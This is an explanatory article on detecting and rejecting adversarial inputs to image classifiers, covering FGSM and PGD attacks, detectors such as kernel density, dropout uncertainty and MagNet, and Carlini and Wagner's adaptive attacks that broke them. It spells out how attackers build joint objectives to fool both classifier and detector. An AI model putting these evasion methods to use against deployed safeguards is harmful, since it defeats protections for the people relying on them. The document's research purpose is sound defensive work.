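# Detecting and Rejecting Adversarial Inputs at Test Time with Knowledge of the Data Distribution

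## What it means to defend a model at test time with knowledge of its data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research uses image classifiers, although the problem occurs in nearly every domain where people use neural networks. One broad family of defences leaves the trained model unchanged and compares each incoming input with what the defender knows about normal, unattacked data. The defender can then refuse to classify the input, flag it for someone to look at, or try to undo the alteration. How well this works depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about the defence. Many detectors looked excellent until someone designed an attack to fool the detector as well as the model.

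### One altered photograph

The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a neural network that names the objects in photographs, classified it as a gibbon.

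What matters is the direction of the shift. A classifier has a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the output for input $x$ gets further from the correct label $y$ (here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues kept only the sign of each entry and multiplied by the allowed size:

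$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

They called this the fast gradient sign method. Such a small $\eta$ does so much damage because its effects add up across the input. In a single linear unit whose weight vector $w$ has $n$ entries of average magnitude $m$, moving every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. The change per pixel stays at $\epsilon$ however large the picture is, but $n$ grows with the picture and is about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in that sum, which is why ordinary camera noise doesn't make a model mistake a panda for a gibbon.

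The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list the common measures: $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed. The budget is a rough stand-in for the requirement that a person would still see the same thing. A real attacker can exceed it, but without some such limit one can't say what a defence has to withstand.

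A single gradient step is a weak attack. The standard stronger one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used as their main tool. Against an $L_\infty$ budget it goes like this:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the clean input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
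3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, pull it back to the edge of the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, then try again from other random starting points and keep the worst result.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ for the pulling back:

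$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. Based on these experiments, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD has been the standard attack ever since. This matters for detectors because PGD can be used to increase any function the attacker can differentiate. If the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss, the same procedure searches for inputs that fool the classifier and pass the detector.

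### Acting before or after the input arrives

The main alternative to test-time defence is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues treat it as a problem with an attack nested inside it. For $N$ training inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and an $L_\infty$ budget, it comes to this:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

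The inner part finds the worst allowed perturbation of each training input, and the outer part adjusts the parameters so that the model does well on the perturbed input. In 2017 this produced a network with 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Once training ends, the model is a fixed function, so it processes a suspicious input the same way as any other.

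An "active" defence, in the sense used here, works at test time, on each input as it arrives. *MadNet* (Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv, 2019) makes the same distinction between active algorithms, which process the network's input or output at prediction time, and passive ones, which change the training, the loss function or the architecture. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's life into five stages and describes the last, inference, as the stage where the defender controls only the input samples and tries to reject or correct the malicious ones. Active and passive defences can easily be combined, but active ones require extra computation on every query, including the overwhelming majority that nobody has tampered with.

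The word "active" is used inconsistently, so it is safer to check when a defence acts than to rely on its label. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) uses it for defences that dynamically control a system's responses, for instance by rejecting or misleading a suspicious user, which is close to the sense above. But *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) uses "active" for strengthening a system before any attack, and *When AI reviews science* (2026) classes detectors and sanitizers as "passive defences". In the related literature on model theft, *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) also classes attack detection as passive and reserves "active" for perturbing the model's outputs. Other writers use "reactive" and "proactive" instead.

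In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) give a theoretical answer to whether a defender can gain by acting at test time. The defender draws samples from the data distribution, trains a model, and gives the attacker both the model and a rule for flagging inputs, keeping only a random string private. The attacker replies with a batch of inputs. An ordinary defence must answer with the published model, while an "Active Adversarial Defense" may compute its answers after seeing the batch, with access to fresh samples from the distribution. Either kind succeeds if, against every attacker within the resource limit, the answers are mostly right or the rule flags the batch at a noticeably different rate from a natural batch.

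Gluch and colleagues then construct a generative task, one where an input can have many valid answers, on which the two kinds of defence differ in strength. An active defender with about $K$ training samples and about $\sqrt{K}$ more at inference withstands attackers limited to about $K$ samples. No published model trained on about $K$ samples withstands even attackers with about $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. They built the task for the proof, which rests on cryptographic assumptions, so the result is little evidence about natural tasks such as classifying photographs. It does show that a defender who sees the input first can sometimes withstand attacks that no model prepared in advance with a comparable number of samples could.

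### Estimate, score, threshold, act

Nearly all the defences in this family start from the premise that adversarial examples lie at points with low probability under the clean distribution (the probability distribution that normal inputs come from). Goodfellow and colleagues compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on naturally occurring data but exposed as fake at such low-probability points. If the premise holds, a defender with a good enough estimate of the clean distribution should be able to detect adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner dispute it, arguing that the properties people believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

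The defender knows the clean distribution only through samples, typically the training set plus some held-out data. From these, the defender might estimate a full probability model of images, the typical activations for each class in the network's layers, or just how much the classifier's output normally changes under a slight blur. The defender then uses the estimate to compute a score $s(x)$, where a higher score means the input $x$ is less typical of clean data.

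The defender then sets the threshold $\tau$ by running the detector on clean inputs not used in the estimation and picking $\tau$ so that only a chosen share of them score above it. With 10,000 held-out images and a target of 1%, $\tau$ sits just below the hundredth-highest score. With a target of 0.1%, $\tau$ depends on only the ten highest-scoring images. A count of ten varies by chance by about three in either direction, so very low targets need a lot of clean data.

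When an input scores above $\tau$, the defender can reject it, flag it, or try to correct it. Rejection means giving no prediction. Flagging means returning the prediction with a warning or sending the case to a human. Correction means trying to recover the right answer. *DAD* (2022), for example, detects suspicious images and then classifies only their low-frequency content, on the theory that the attack is mostly in the fine detail. Inputs below $\tau$ receive the usual prediction. Some methods score a whole batch or a user's recent queries instead of a single input.

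The defender can set the threshold without adversarial examples, so it isn't tied to the attacks the defender already knows about. The defender also controls how often the detector flags clean inputs, as long as the clean data stay the same. A new camera or a new season can spoil the calibration even without an attacker. The downside is that the procedure doesn't control how many attacks the detector catches, which depends on the attacker.

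### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, test detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know the detector exists and builds adversarial examples against the classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner treat resisting this attacker as a minimum that any detector should meet easily. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and designs a loss that covers both models. This adaptive attack takes some skill, because Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious loss function often makes a detector look much more robust than it is. An attacker with intermediate knowledge knows the type of defence and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and attack that, and the results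 often transfer.

Other attackers know nothing about the model's internals and can only send queries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues study the hardest version, where the system returns only a label, without probabilities. The attacker can't compute a gradient directly, so they start with an image that already belongs to the class they want, which counts as an adversarial example with a very large perturbation. They then move it step by step towards the original image, checking after each query that the label hasn't flipped back. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that, given enough queries, such attacks can be as effective as attacks with full access to the model. If the system visibly rejects suspicious inputs, the attacker can also learn from the rejections.

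For most published detectors, the perfect-knowledge result is the informative one. A zero-knowledge result measures only how well the detector recognises attacks that weren't trying to avoid it. Few real attackers will have a company's detector on their own machine, but the standard argument in computer security is that designs leak, and a defence that depends on a secret mechanism fails all at once when they do. A secret key is different because the defender can replace it, and the private string in Gluch and colleagues' set-up is a secret of that kind.

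### Measuring a detector

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags. Neither rate is enough on its own, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true-positive rate, so the useful figure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on CIFAR-10 that had done very well on handwritten digits. Even against attackers who didn't know the detectors were there, catching 70% of the attacks meant flagging 40% of the clean images.

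Many papers instead report AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently in practice. If 1.5% of clean inputs score above every adversarial example and the rest score below, the AUC is 0.985, yet at a 1% false-positive rate the detector catches nothing, because the threshold falls among that 1.5%. A second detector that scores 97% of adversarial examples above all clean inputs and scatters the other 3% at random among them also has an AUC of 0.985, but it catches about 97% at the same false-positive rate. AUC also depends on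 the attacks used to compute it, so a high value against zero-knowledge attacks doesn't show that a detector will catch adaptive ones.

Unlike the other two measures, the bypass rate accounts for whether the classifier was wrong. It is the share of adversarial examples that fool the classifier and that the detector accepts. An evaluation should not count an attack as a success if the detector accepts the image but the model still classifies it correctly.

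The most complete measure scores the classifier and detector as a single system. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, who used it to prove that robust detection at distance $\epsilon$ is equivalent, computing time aside, to robust classification at $\epsilon/2$, writes the option to reject as an extra output $\bot$ and defines the robust risk with detection as

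$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\, f(x)\ne y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\} \;\text{ for some } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon \,\right]$$

The system fails on a test point if it misclassifies or rejects the clean input $x$, or if it accepts and mislabels any $\hat{x}$ within the budget. Rejecting clean inputs must count as failure, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would score perfectly. Suppose a system misclassifies 40 of 1,000 clean test images and rejects another 10, and for 250 of the rest an attacker finds a perturbation that the system accepts and mislabels. The robust risk with detection is then at least 30%.

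Robust error is defined over every allowed perturbation, and no one can check them all. Researchers instead run an attack such as PGD and count the inputs on which it succeeds, which gives only a lower bound on the error. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is. A defence can also look more robust by hiding the gradients that PGD needs without removing the adversarial examples, a failure called gradient masking.

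### When almost every input is clean

The formula for robust risk assumes an attack on every test point. Deployed systems mostly receive clean inputs, so most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are adversarial, and the detector catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 clean inputs), so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

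Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. The numbers above bear him out. If the detector caught all 100 attacks instead of 90, the share of real alarms would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Lowering the false-positive rate does far more, if one supposes (generously) that the catch rate stays at 90% while the threshold goes up:

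| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The bottom row is hard to reach and hard to verify. The usual CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% amounts to one image.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged inputs. Running a correction step ten thousand extra times may do little harm, but refusing ten thousand customers, or sending that many cases to a human reviewer, could lead the operator to switch the detector off. The attacker can also raise the base rate by trying repeatedly. If a detector catches each attempt with probability 0.9, and the attempts are independent, ten tries get at least one adversarial example through about 65% of the time. Real attempts by one attacker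 tend to resemble each other, though, and a defender who records past queries can look for that resemblance.

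## The first detectors and the attacks built to pass them, 2013 to 2017

Attackers used the clean distribution before most defenders did. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked classifiers that separate malicious files from legitimate ones. Their attack included a term that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate files. In 2017, one of the best-known detectors used almost the same quantity to decide which images to reject.

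### An attack that imitates clean data

The classifiers in Biggio and colleagues' experiments compute a number $g(x)$, which is positive for inputs they label malicious and negative for inputs they label legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious input $x$ and looks for a nearby $x'$ with $g(x')$ as low as possible. Plain gradient descent often fails at this because it wanders into regions that contained no training data. Nothing in training constrained $g$ there, so it may be flat, or the attacker's estimate of it may be wrong. Biggio and colleagues therefore rewarded the attack for staying close to legitimate samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

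$$\min_{x'} \; g(x') - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\left(\frac{x'-x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to } d(x',x)\le d_{\max}$$

The kernel $k$ measures similarity, which falls with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth $h$. The sum is large where many legitimate samples lie close together, so it is a simple estimate of the density of legitimate data. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about this density. They called this the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as ordinary traffic.

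They tried the attack on PDF files, describing each file by its counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removing content tends to corrupt the file. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The mimicry term made this attack less successful because it led to a longer path. It made attacks on neural networks much more successful, because the networks' output was so flat far from the boundary that gradient descent without the term couldn't start on many files. Without the mimicry term, attackers who had no access to the classifier did almost as well by training a substitute on only 100 samples, labelled by querying the target.

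Biggio and colleagues also saw that a defender could use the same idea by having the classifier treat sparsely populated regions as suspect. Attackers would then have to imitate legitimate files, which a malicious PDF can't do completely because it must still contain a working exploit. The researchers warned that this defense would probably produce more false positives. It would also constrain adversarial photographs less, since they already have to look like ordinary photographs.

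### What the detectors measured

Most detectors from 2016 and 2017 assumed that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than clean data. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, defended this assumption by arguing that a classifier would classify adversarial examples correctly if they followed the distribution it had learned. One weakness of this argument is that classifiers also misclassify some ordinary test images, which come from the clean distribution. Two distributions can also differ without the difference being visible in any single image, so Grosse and colleagues applied a statistical test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to batches and used another method for single inputs.

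*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used principal component analysis (PCA) to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. PCA ranks directions by how much the training images vary along them. The lowest-ranked directions are combinations of pixels that hardly vary from one clean image to the next. Hendrycks and Gimpel divided an image's coefficient along each direction by that coefficient's usual spread, then used the variance of the low-ranked coefficients as the score. Against the fast gradient sign method, this gave an AUC of 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Against an iterative attack, it gave 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on MNIST.

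Hendrycks and Gimpel then tried to beat their own detector with an attack that had to keep this variance within one standard deviation of the average for clean images. The attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They still warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, moved the comparison inside the classifier. They assumed that clean images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible images, and that adversarial perturbations push an image off it. The last hidden layer of a network should make this surface simpler, so they estimated density there. For an input $x$ that the classifier labels $t$, let $X_t$ be the training images of class $t$ and $\phi(x)$ the activations of the last hidden layer.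 The kernel density estimate is

$$\hat K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

If an altered picture of a cat is classified as "dog", the detector compares the picture's activations with those of the training images of dogs and treats a low density estimate as suspicious. The bandwidth $\sigma$ needs tuning because too small a value produces a spike at every training image with gaps between them, while too large a value blurs away real structure.

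A density estimate has trouble with an adversarial example that lies very close to the wrong class's data. For those cases, Feinman and colleagues measured how uncertain the network was. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. They left it on at test time, ran each input through the network $T = 50$ times to get outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$, and computed how much the outputs varied:

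$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \hat y_j^\top \hat y_j - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \hat y_j\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \hat y_j\Big)$$

If every run gives the same output, $U(x)$ is zero. A logistic regression on the uncertainty and density scores reached an AUC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, averaged over several attacks. The harmless inputs included images with random noise of a similar size, so the detector wasn't just reacting to noise. But when an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 continued well past the decision boundary, uncertainty rose above that of the original image in only 4% of cases. The density estimate fell in 99% of them, so here the combined detector was relying on density alone. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 survey, also objected that the uncertainty score only works for networks with dropout.

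Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, first tried a detector much like Hendrycks and Gimpel's on the activations of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It separated adversarial from clean images with 99% accuracy, but they abandoned it because it relied on low-ranked principal components, which contributed almost nothing to the classification. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore remove the traces of the attack from those components with almost no effect on the classification.

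Their replacement summarises the output values of each convolutional filter (a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image) by their extremes, quartiles and normalised PCA coefficients. These statistics go to a chain of SVMs, one per layer. An image leaves the chain as soon as one SVM is confident that it is normal; otherwise it goes on to the next one. The detector was about 91% accurate on one network and 83% on another. Li and Li argued that gradient attacks couldn't work against the detector because its features aren't differentiable, but this gives little protection. *Wild Patterns* (2017) notes that an attacker can train a differentiable substitute for such a model and attack that instead.

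Two further methods trained on adversarial examples instead of relying on clean data alone. Grosse and colleagues added an extra output class to the classifier and trained it to put adversarial examples there. This caught over 80% of them on two of three datasets, and on the third it forced the attacker to use a perturbation 150% larger. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, left the classifier unchanged and attached a small detector network to one of its middle layers. The performance of such detectors depends on the attacks used in training. Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones, although one trained on small perturbations did reasonably well on large ones.

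### The joint objective

Metzen and colleagues also asked what would happen if the attacker had the detector's gradients. They changed the attack to increase a weighted sum of two losses,

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{cls}}(x', y) + \sigma\, J_{\text{det}}(x', 1),$$

where $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss on the true label $y$ and $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial". (This $\sigma$ is a weight between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the bandwidth above.) With $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4, the classifier's accuracy fell below 30% and the detector did little better than guessing. When they retrained the detector against such attacks, its accuracy stayed above 70%, where guessing gives 50%.

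Most adaptive attacks on detectors follow the same pattern. For a suspicion score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$, the attacker solves something like

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\Big(\ell_{\text{cls}}(x') + \lambda \max\big(s(x')-\tau,\,0\big)\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small, $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is low when the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the last term is zero once the detector accepts the input. The constants $c$ and $\lambda$ balance the terms. Biggio and colleagues' objective already had this structure, with $g$ for the classifier and the negative density as the score, although they added the density term to help the search rather than to pass a detector.

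A fixed, differentiable score is open to this attack because the attacker can compute its gradient just as easily as the classifier's. The gradient shows which small changes would lower the score, and moving at right angles to it leaves the score roughly unchanged. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker who holds one score constant can still move in 3,071 independent directions. Unless the classifier's gradient is parallel to the score's, the attacker can make progress against the classifier without triggering the detector. This reasoning only covers small steps, so it doesn't prove that the attack will succeed within a given budget.

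The defender also has to accept nearly all clean images, including strange ones, so an adversarial example only has to look less strange than the oddest few per cent. And because the score doesn't change between attempts, the attacker can run thousands of steps on a private copy before submitting anything.

### Ten detectors put to the test

Carlini and Wagner gathered ten defences from seven papers, including all of those described above, and tested them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their unprotected networks had an accuracy of 99.4% and 91.5%. Each attack aimed for a particular wrong class $t$ and used the objective

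$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ before conversion to a probability. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far ahead class $t$ has to be, and a search over $c$ finds a small perturbation that works. They measured a detector's worth by how much it raised the average $L_2$ size of the perturbation, which was 2.05 for the unprotected MNIST network.

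They tested the defences against zero-knowledge, perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge attackers. The limited-knowledge attacker had to use a substitute model. The table gives the zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge results for the nine defences that score or process single images. The tenth defence, Grosse and colleagues' batch test, failed even against the zero-knowledge attacker.

| Defence | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
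|---|---|---|
| Extra outlier class | MNIST: 98.5% detected | Always succeeds; MNIST perturbation grows from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate detector network on the image | MNIST: 98% detected | Always succeeds; 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Detector network on hidden layers | CIFAR-10: 81% detected at a 28% false-positive rate | Succeeds; CIFAR-10 perturbation grows from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Low-ranked principal components | Detects on MNIST, no difference on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by changing only high-ranked components |
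| Classifier that sees only high-ranked components | Not reported | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Convolutional filter statistics, first layer | MNIST: 62% detected at a 37% false-positive rate; CIFAR-10: 56% at 40% | Not reported |
| Blurring the image before classifying | MNIST: undoes 80% of attacks | Succeeds with no larger perturbation |
| Kernel density | Detects on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 to 3.81 |
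| Dropout uncertainty | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; MNIST 2.05 to 3.68, CIFAR-10 about five times larger, to 1.1 |

The detectors that were neural networks did worst. To attack the separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra class, which the function outputs whenever the detector raises an alarm. They could then attack this function like an ordinary classifier. The same method defeated Metzen and colleagues' detector. That detector had caught 99% of attacks made with simpler methods, but even its zero-knowledge result was much worse than the original tests had suggested.

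The principal-component detector had perfect scores on MNIST because of a quirk of the dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a larger frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of border pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance, so an attack that turns a border pixel even slightly grey produces an enormous score. This presumably explains why Hendrycks and Gimpel saw adversarial digits more than ten billion standard deviations from the clean average. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on that dataset. They evaded the detector on MNIST by changing only the high-ranked components, which left the low-ranked ones exactly as they were in the clean image. This attack didn't need the penalty that Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried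 to balance against the classifier's loss.

Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 because, in 80% of cases, the adversarial example had a higher density than the clean image it came from. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite for 92% of their images, but they had used a less accurate network and another version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, one that changes as few pixels as possible. So whether density rose or fell depended on the attack or the network, which is a problem for a score meant to capture something all adversarial examples have in common.

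On MNIST, kernel density forced the attacker to make larger changes to the images. Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusted it with the joint objective, using $-\log \hat K$ as the score. They aimed for the median density of the training images, which was higher than the detector required. The attack succeeded with a change of 3.81, which people could begin to notice. At first, it used only 100 randomly chosen training images to estimate the density. An attacker who had just 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, did equally well.

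Dropout uncertainty held up best, and it also shows how easily an evaluation can flatter a defence. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack used the extra-class trick, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The trouble was that the uncertainty score is computed from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single constant $c$ kept the terms in balance. They then dropped the uncertainty score from the objective. Instead, they fixed $K$ random dropout patterns, which gives $K$ slightly different networks $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$, and looked for an image that all of them assign to the wrong class:

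$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If all the networks give the same wrong answer, the uncertainty is low and the detector accepts the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If the evaluation had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust.

The attacker needed a larger perturbation to evade the dropout defence, because fooling many random versions of a network is about as hard as fooling a network one can't see. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 were still invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence of the ten that wasn't completely broken, and they considered randomness the most promising direction for future work.

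Hiding the parameters didn't protect the other detectors either. On MNIST, an attacker using a substitute trained on the other half of the data beat the outlier-class detector 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed against an unprotected network. Against the dropout detector, 90% of the adversarial examples transferred, and raising this to 98% required 15% larger perturbations.

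### How to test a detector, and what remained untested

Most of Carlini and Wagner's advice for later papers follows from these failures. They asked researchers to use strong iterative attacks rather than rely on the fast gradient sign method alone, because most defences that detect it fail against stronger attacks. They also advised researchers to attack their own defence with full knowledge of it, by minimising a differentiable function that is low when the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the input. They recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate as well as accuracy, and testing on more than MNIST. Finally, they asked researchers to release their code, which had not been done for seven of the ten defences.

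Because the code was missing, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those defences from their descriptions, and their account of at least one differs from the original. They describe Li and Li's chain as accepting an image only if every layer accepts it, and report that it wrongly flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. In Li and Li's own account, one confident layer is enough to accept an image, so the chain can't flag more clean images than its first layer does. This difference doesn't affect the poor results for the first layer, but it probably affects the 92% and 98% figures. Carlini and Wagner also tested the chain only on small images, whereas Li and Li had designed it for ImageNet.

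Carlini and Wagner attacked Feinman and colleagues' two scores separately, although the original detector combined them. Hendrycks and Gimpel had also suggested combining several imperfect detectors, so that evading all of them would require a more visible change to the image. Carlini and Wagner's study doesn't settle whether combining detectors would have worked. It also measured success by average perturbation. An average of 3.81 shows that attacks exist at about that size, but not the share of images on which an attacker limited to smaller perturbations would fail.

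Carlini and Wagner broke ten specific detectors, but they proved nothing about detectors in general. They concluded only that no intrinsic properties known at the time separated adversarial examples from ordinary images. A better estimate of the clean distribution could still have revealed such a property. None of the ten detectors used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress clean images and rebuild them. MagNet, another defence from 2017, was based on one.

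## Scoring images with generative models, 2017 to 2026

The detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke each measured one aspect of an image, such as a few principal components or the density of a network's activations. A generative model is trained to capture the whole distribution of clean images, so that it can rebuild a clean image, produce a new one or compute an image's probability. Researchers hoped that such a model would give adversarial images a low probability or fail to rebuild them, whichever attack had produced them. This kind of detector wouldn't need adversarial examples for training or depend on the classifier it protected.

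### Rebuilding the image

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained an autoencoder $ae$ on clean images only and used its reconstruction error as the score:

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

The autoencoder should return a clean image almost unchanged but alter an adversarial one, because it has only learned to reproduce clean images. On MNIST, one detector used $p=1$ and another used $p=2$, each with a threshold set to flag at most 0.1% of held-out clean digits.

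Very small perturbations barely change $E$. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen therefore added detectors that run the classifier on both $x$ and $ae(x)$ and measure the distance between the two sets of class probabilities. If an image passes every detector, the classifier labels the rebuilt version instead of the original. They call this step the reformer.

When attackers knew the classifier but not the defense, MagNet rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of adversarial MNIST digits for nine of ten attacks, and 92% for the tenth. On CIFAR-10 the rate ranged from 76% to 100%, and the defense lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

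Meng and Chen tested informed attackers only after removing the detectors, because the attack they used could handle only one network. The attack treated the reformer and the classifier as a single network and reduced accuracy to zero. To counter this, they trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each input. Accuracy was then 80% to 82% against an attacker who had targeted one of the eight, which is roughly what the attacker's one-in-eight chance of targeting the right autoencoder would produce. Accuracy was about 92% when the attacker had targeted the wrong autoencoder and zero when they had targeted the right one, and seven eighths of 92% is 81%. An attacker could also look for images that fool all eight autoencoders at once, much as Carlini and Wagner did against a defense that used dropout.

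Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet later in 2017, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They trained their own autoencoders and used them to find images that also fooled MagNet, with only slightly larger perturbations.

Even in the zero-knowledge setting, MagNet didn't stop every attack. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) tests it against EAD, an attack that penalises the total absolute change to the image and so tends to concentrate the change in fewer pixels. At one setting, MagNet failed to detect or correct about 70% of these examples. Retraining the autoencoders to minimise absolute error didn't solve the problem. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) points out that this attacker, like those in the original tests, didn't know about MagNet.

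MagNet may also have learned less about the clean distribution than its description suggests. Its CIFAR-10 autoencoder had no pooling, and its hidden layers kept three channels at full resolution, so each held as many values as the image. Meng and Chen trained it to remove random noise, so it was probably closer to a learned smoothing filter than to a model of what cats and lorries look like.

### A probability for every pixel

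Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a model that gives an actual probability. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from those before it, going through the image row by row, and multiplies the predictions together:

$$p_{\text{CNN}}(X) = \prod_i p_{\text{CNN}}(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

To decide whether a new image $X'$ is suspiciously improbable, they ranked it against the $N$ training images and turned the rank into a p-value:

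$$p = \frac{1}{N+1}\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big[p_{\text{CNN}}(X_i) \le p_{\text{CNN}}(X')\big]\right)$$

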